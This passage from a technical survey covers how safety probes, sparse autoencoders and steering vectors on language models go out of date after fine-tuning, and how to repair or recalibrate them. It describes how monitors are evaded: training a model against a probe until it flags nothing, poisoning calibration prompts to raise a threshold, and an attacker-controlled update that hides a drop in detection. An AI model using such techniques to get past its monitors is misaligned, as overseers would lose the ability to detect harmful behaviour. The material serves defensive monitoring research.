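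Like the probes in earlier sections, the monitor can still rank models well when its threshold is no longer right. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it to models fine-tuned on all their weights instead of through LoRA adapters, its AUC was still above 0.9, but it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a random forest fitted to the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and refitting it on that model reduced the miss rate to 16%. A monitor calibrated on healthy models also failed on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning, and recalibration didn't fully fix this. Calibrating the monitor requires examples of dangerous fine-tunes, so it is suited to detecting a known kind of misalignment and not to finding new ones.

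### Comparisons in developers' audits

According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release to follow how evaluation awareness emerged during training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) lists two methods in its discussion of how internal representations changed during training. One compares the model's internals. The other, logit diff amplification, exaggerates the differences between two models' next-token scores so that rare new behaviours appear more often in the output.

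More recent audits use SAE latents extensively. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) describes them as one of several practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning and how post-training affected what it calls transgressive actions. *Section 4b*, from an independent online summary of that card, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and checked latents for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. This is closer to Wang and colleagues' approach than to a crosscoder, because it follows chosen latents through training instead of searching for new ones.

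It also depends on those latents keeping their function. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, includes the card's caveats that a latent's effect can change during post-training and that the SAE analyses used various early versions of the model. A latent that becomes more active between two snapshots is therefore worth investigating, but it may no longer promote the same behaviour. To check, an auditor would have to steer with it in both snapshots, as Wang and colleagues did.

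## Can an outdated tool be repaired for less than it costs to rebuild?

Repairing an outdated tool usually takes less work than rebuilding it, but the saving is often small for a probe, because refitting one takes little work. A probe can be repaired without new labels by moving its threshold or by fitting a map that converts the new model's activations back into the old model's. Such maps repaired every probe that needed it in Duan's benchmark, but in Shire and Kim's tests they also disturbed thresholds that had been working. Repairing an SAE saves much more, because SAEs take far more computation to train.

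### What each repair needs

| Repair | What it needs after the update | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | stored harmless prompts | scores that have shifted or spread out |
| New means and standard deviations | the prompts used to fit the probe | a shift or change of spread in each coordinate |
| Realignment | unlabelled prompts, with activations from both models | a direction that has moved |
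| Small new probe | a few labelled prompts | a direction that has moved |
| Full refit | the whole labelled training set | anything except lost information |

Duan ranks retraining among the most demanding options on this list, but it often needs no new labels, because whether a prompt asks for help with a crime doesn't depend on the model. An operator who kept the labelled prompts only has to run them through the new model and repeat the logistic regression. A model can process a few thousand prompts quickly.

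Labels do go out of date if they describe what the model does, such as whether it refuses or solves a problem correctly. Another model can sometimes supply new ones. Bakker and Louizos had six chat models each answer 1,000 prompts from each of two datasets, and used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to label the answers safe or unsafe.

A production probe takes more work to refit. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 random seeds and kept the best performer on validation data. Training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, partly because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. They avoided most of that cost by using designs that work on long prompts after training only on short ones.

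Refitting is especially important if developers have trained the model against the probe itself. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, such training lowered the frozen probe's scores until it flagged no harmful answers. When the researchers kept refitting probes during training, the probes' directions rotated by up to about 90° from the original.

### Mapping new activations back to old ones

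To realign a probe, an operator runs the same n prompts through both models. This gives pairs of activations, xᵢ from the old model and xᵢ′ from the new one. The operator then looks for the matrix A that minimises

Σ |A(xᵢ′ − m′) − (xᵢ − m)|²,

where m and m′ are the two models' average activations on these prompts. From then on, every new activation x′ becomes A(x′ − m′) + m before the frozen probe reads it. In the toy model of the first section, one update moved the harmful centre from (3, 0) to (0, 3). If it did so by turning every activation by 90°, A turns them back and the AUC returns from 0.50 to 0.98. If the update had erased the information, no A could bring it back.

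With a linear probe, the map adds no running cost. Since

w·(A(x′ − m′) + m) + b = (Aᵀw)·x′ + a constant,

the realigned probe is just another linear probe, with weights Aᵀw. But for activations with 4,096 coordinates, A has 16.8 million entries, and the probe has only 4,097 numbers to set. Estimating the first to obtain the second is a roundabout method if labelled prompts are available. It makes more sense if they are not, or if many probes share a layer, because one map serves them all.

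Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer and tested the maps on 216 cells. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. Of the 216 cells, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Duan had also prepared score calibration, small probes fitted on a few labels, and full retraining, but never needed them, so the benchmark doesn't show how they compare.

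The criterion is lenient because meeting either condition is enough. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.69 would count as repaired at 0.71, with only 8% of the loss recovered. The actual results were much better. The probe for private information, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, returned to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. The probe for harmful requests reached 0.954 to 0.958, slightly above its original 0.951. These are the best label-free results for each update, so they may slightly overstate how well the repair works. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the gains came from a real correspondence between the two models.

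Realignment doesn't always work this well. According to Shire and Kim, the anonymous submission *Fighting the drift* found that aligning activations without labels closed much of the gap between frozen and refit probes, but sometimes fell short of the refit probe or did worse than the frozen one. That study followed models through all of post-training, while Duan's updates were small adapters. Larger changes may be harder to reverse with a single linear map.

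### What realignment does to the threshold

Duan's criterion uses only AUC. Shire and Kim tested whether a realigned probe also keeps its false-positive rate at the old threshold. Because Duan doesn't say how to fit A, they tried two common methods.

Some restriction on A is necessary because 1,000 prompts can't determine its 16.8 million entries. A ridge map adds a penalty on the squared entries of A to the sum above, but A can still stretch, shrink and mix the coordinates. An orthogonal Procrustes map allows only rotations and reflections (AᵀA = I), so it preserves all distances between activations.

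They fitted both maps on the 1,000 harmless prompts used to set the threshold. They counted the false-positive rate as off target if it was more than 1.5 times the target or less than two thirds of it.

| Updates | Untouched probe off target | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral | – | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

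*The figures for the untouched probe use the ratio of the false-positive rates after and before the update, so they are approximate.*

In the second phase, the ridge map thus moved the rate off target in about six comparisons where the frozen probe would have stayed on target. AUC didn't reveal the problem, since every realigned probe met Duan's criteria. The frozen probes had all met them too, so there was no lost AUC to recover. These tests therefore measure a side effect of realignment and don't contradict Duan's finding that it can restore a lost ranking.

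Shrinkage is one possible explanation. Where the prompts contain little information about how to reverse a change, a ridge map predicts something close to the average, which pulls the scores together. If it pulls harmless scores 10% closer to their mean, a threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations from the mean becomes 2.59 away, and the false-positive rate falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The order of the scores stays the same. But Shire and Kim's evidence for this explanation is mixed. They predicted that Procrustes maps would keep the spread of the scores within 5% of the original and that ridge maps would reduce it to between 70% and 95% of the original, and this prediction failed.

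The choice of prompts may also matter, because a map fitted only on harmless prompts contains no information about how fine-tuning moved the activations for harmful ones. In a separate test, Shire and Kim fitted ridge maps on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. They had expected these maps to do worse than no repair in at least four of seven updates, but at the layer the probe used, the maps did not do worse in any of them.

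An operator who realigns a probe should also set a new threshold. After realignment with Procrustes maps, a shift and a change of spread in the scores explained the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in all 81 cases, and a new threshold can compensate for both. The threshold should be set on different prompts from those used to fit the map, because a map with millions of free parameters will fit its own prompts better than new ones.

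### Updating the means and standard deviations

A simpler repair is to recompute the means and standard deviations that a probe uses to rescale its input, without changing its weights. When Shire and Kim did this with the probe's original training prompts, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target across the nine first-phase comparisons. When they used live traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the rate was 5 to 24 times its target. In eight of the nine comparisons, this was worse than no repair.

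The difference comes from the share of harmful prompts. In the toy model, a training set that is half harmful has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.8 along the first coordinate, so the threshold of 2.33 becomes (2.33 − 1.5)/1.8 = 0.46 after rescaling. Harmless prompts alone have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the operator rescales with the harmless-only values and keeps the threshold at 0.46, the probe flags about 32% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, even though the model hasn't changed.

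### Probes designed to transfer

Bakker and Louizos change the probe's input instead of repairing the probe later. They choose k example prompts, called anchors, and describe every other input by its angle to each of them. Let g(x) be the model's activations at several layers, joined into one long vector. The probe reads

R(x) = [s(g(x), g(a₁)), …, s(g(x), g(aₖ))], with s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (|u||v|)).

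It has one weight per anchor, so it can run on a model of any width or depth. The single-layer version uses the activation at one layer as g(x).

They tested these probes on the same XSTest prompts and refusal fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 where their standard probes had gone out of date. They did not update the probes or the anchors' old activations.

| Model | Update | Examples | Standard probe | Anchored, six layers joined | Anchored, single layer |
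|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | QLoRA | 256 | −9.3 | −4.2 | −7.4 |
| 3B | QLoRA | 512 | −9.8 | −3.3 | −7.1 |
| 3B | LoRA | 256 | −9.7 | −3.3 | −6.8 |
| 3B | LoRA | 512 | −8.0 | −3.6 | −4.0 |
| 7B | QLoRA | 256 | −4.8 | −0.1 | −6.7 |
| 7B | QLoRA | 512 | −5.8 | −1.2 | −7.5 |
| 7B | LoRA | 256 | −8.1 | −0.3 | −13.0 |
| 7B | LoRA | 512 | −5.1 | −0.4 | −6.5 |

*Change in AUC, in points of 0.01. The standard and single-layer columns average over the same six layers.*

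Anchored probes on six layers lost less than half as much AUC as standard probes on the 3B model, and almost none on the 7B model. But their use of angles may not be the main reason they held up better. The single-layer version also uses angles, and on the 7B model it lost more than the standard probe after every update. Testing a standard probe on the same six joined layers would show how much of the benefit comes from combining layers. The six-layer probes also started at an AUC above 0.99, where the same loss of separation lowers AUC by fewer points.

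Recomputing the anchors' activations with the new model should help in theory. If fine-tuning rotated all activations together, the angle between an activation and a recomputed anchor would be the same as before. Bakker and Louizos tried this. In the single-layer version's worst case, it reduced the loss from 13.0 to 6.7 points, but it didn't reliably help the six-layer version. On the 3B model with 512 LoRA examples, the six-layer version's loss rose from 3.6 to 6.5 points, so fine-tuning evidently does more than rotate all activations together.

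### Unrelated models

Bakker and Louizos designed anchored probes mainly for models from separate training runs, where ordinary probes fail. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same width and depth, yet ordinary probes moved between them performed at chance. Anchored probes worked across six chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For recognising unsafe answers, they kept 85% of the AUC above 0.5 achieved by an anchored probe fitted on the target model.

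The researchers chose which model's probe to move by testing each candidate on the other models for which they had labels. This required no labels for the target model, but without them nobody can tell whether the moved probe has failed. One moved probe, which predicts whether a maths solution will be correct, scored 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing, while a probe fitted on that model reached 0.79. Losses were also larger when measured at a fixed false-positive rate than by AUC. On the same maths task with other target models, AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.78, but the share of correct solutions that the probe recognised at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 49% to 39%.

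Linear maps can also connect unrelated models. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Alan Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses affine maps (a matrix plus a constant) to carry SAEs, probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes. The direction of the map depends on the tool. A probe needs a map from the new activations to the old ones, as in Duan's repair. A steering vector needs a map from old to new. If an old activation x corresponds to a new activation x′ ≈ Bx + c, the steering vector r becomes Br. The constant c cancels out because r is a difference of two means. An SAE needs both maps, one to convert the new activation before encoding and the other to convert the reconstruction back.

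*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) also learns maps for steering. Bakker and Louizos point out that this method needs a new map for each pair of models, whereas with anchors each new model only has to process the anchor prompts once. Since such a simple map can connect models with no shared weights, a map could plausibly repair steering vectors and SAEs after fine-tuning. But it would have to preserve the differences that fine-tuning introduced, and results on unrelated models don't show how well it would do that.

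### Training an old SAE a little further

Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on base models made very large errors on a few of the chat models' activations. They largely fixed the problem by training an old SAE further on the chat model. This took 5 million tokens, about 0.6% of the 800 million for a new SAE. So little training was probably enough because most of the dictionary was still useful and only the response to a few unusual activations had to change.

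The choice of text for this extra training matters. Kissane and colleagues used general text, but Galichin and colleagues found that switching from web pages to conversations hurt a base SAE about twice as much as switching from the base model to the chat model. Training the old SAE on conversations run through the chat model, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma Scope 2, addresses both changes. This may take more than 5 million tokens, because the SAE also has to adapt to a new kind of text.

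The latents keep their numbering, so the old labels are easy to carry over, but the extra training can itself make a label wrong. A researcher should reread the texts that activate any latent whose label matters to a conclusion.

### Predicting which probes will fail

An operator with hundreds of probes may want to know which to test first. Duan trained models to predict how much each probe's AUC would change, using information available before testing the probe on the updated model. The inputs include the kind of update, the layer, the monitored property, the probe's original accuracy, and how far apart the two classes are in the old model's activations.

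Duan compared these predictors with simple lookups, such as the average loss of all probes at the same layer after the same update. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right.

| Left out of the training data | Best lookup | Best trained predictor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One kind of update | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |
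| One monitored property | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |

The predictor met Duan's preset criterion for success, a margin of 0.05 in at least two of the four tests. It missed that margin on an unseen model, the test that matters most to an operator without a benchmark of their own. The data covered only two models, so for this test the predictor had to learn from one and predict the other.

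The two largest margins may be overstated. Duan counted merged and unmerged LoRA as different kinds of update, although they give nearly the same model. When Duan left out one of them, the other stayed in the training data, and a trained predictor can use the similarity more easily than a lookup can. Duan also compared the best of 16 trained versions with the best of only eight lookups.

Ranking probes by predicted risk can still save effort. When only 30% of the probes could be tested, this ranking caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large performance drops than a simpler ranking did. A prediction is of little use for a single probe, because running a few hundred test prompts through the new model measures the probe's performance directly.

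### Maintaining deployed probes

Developers have published little about how they maintain probes when the underlying model changes. Kramár and colleagues give the most detailed account of probes close to deployment, but their main experiments keep the model fixed and change the inputs, such as to longer prompts, multi-turn conversations, or jailbreaks. They don't say how often Google DeepMind refits its probes or resets their thresholds. Shire and Kim study what happens when the model underneath a frozen probe is replaced, but they describe this scenario as an assumption, not as something they know a company to do.

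Kramár and colleagues' Gemini research combines a probe with a language model in a way that could help with maintenance. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes requests that score between two thresholds to the language model, which classifies them from their text. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone when about 8% of requests went to the language model. If an update shifted the probe's scores, the share of requests between the thresholds would probably change, which would give the operator an early sign of the shift. The language model's classifications could also serve as provisional labels for refitting the probe, although they would cover only requests between the thresholds unless the operator added a random sample.

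Maintenance can be open to attack. Shire and Kim took the 1,000 harmless prompts used to set a probe's 1% false-positive threshold and replaced ten of them with the highest-scoring harmful prompts. The new threshold was above every harmless score, and the probe caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. Such tampering affected realignment much less, changing the false-positive rate by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cases.

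Shire and Kim also simulated an attacker who controls the update and trains the model to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm. For one of the three categories, detection fell by at least 10 points in three of five runs, and neither the AUC check nor the estimated false-positive rate revealed the drop. A check using 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category detected it in all three runs. Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attack, so an attacker who knew the prompts might get around it.

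### An order of checks

For a probe, this evidence supports the following order:

1. Before retiring the old model, save its activations and scores on a set of harmless, harmful and unlabelled prompts, along with the prompts themselves. Realignment is impossible later without them, unless the old weights are still available.
2. Run the harmless prompts through the new model and, if the false-positive rate has moved, set a new threshold.
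3. Run the labelled harmful prompts through the new model and measure detection at the new threshold, separately for each category of harm.
4. Refit the probe on the old labelled prompts, if their labels are still valid, and compare it with the frozen one on prompts that neither has seen. If both do badly, try another layer or token position, or use a classifier that reads the text.
5. If the labels are missing or out of date, realign the probe, set its threshold on fresh prompts, and label at least a small test set to check the result.

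An operator with valid labels and only a few probes could refit the probes after every update without testing whether the old ones still work. The operator would still need to check the threshold and detection rate, because refitting also changes a probe's scores.

Difference-of-means steering vectors are also usually easier to recompute than to repair. With an SAE, it is better to first measure how much variance it leaves unexplained on the kind of text it will be used on, and to train it further before training a new one from scratch.
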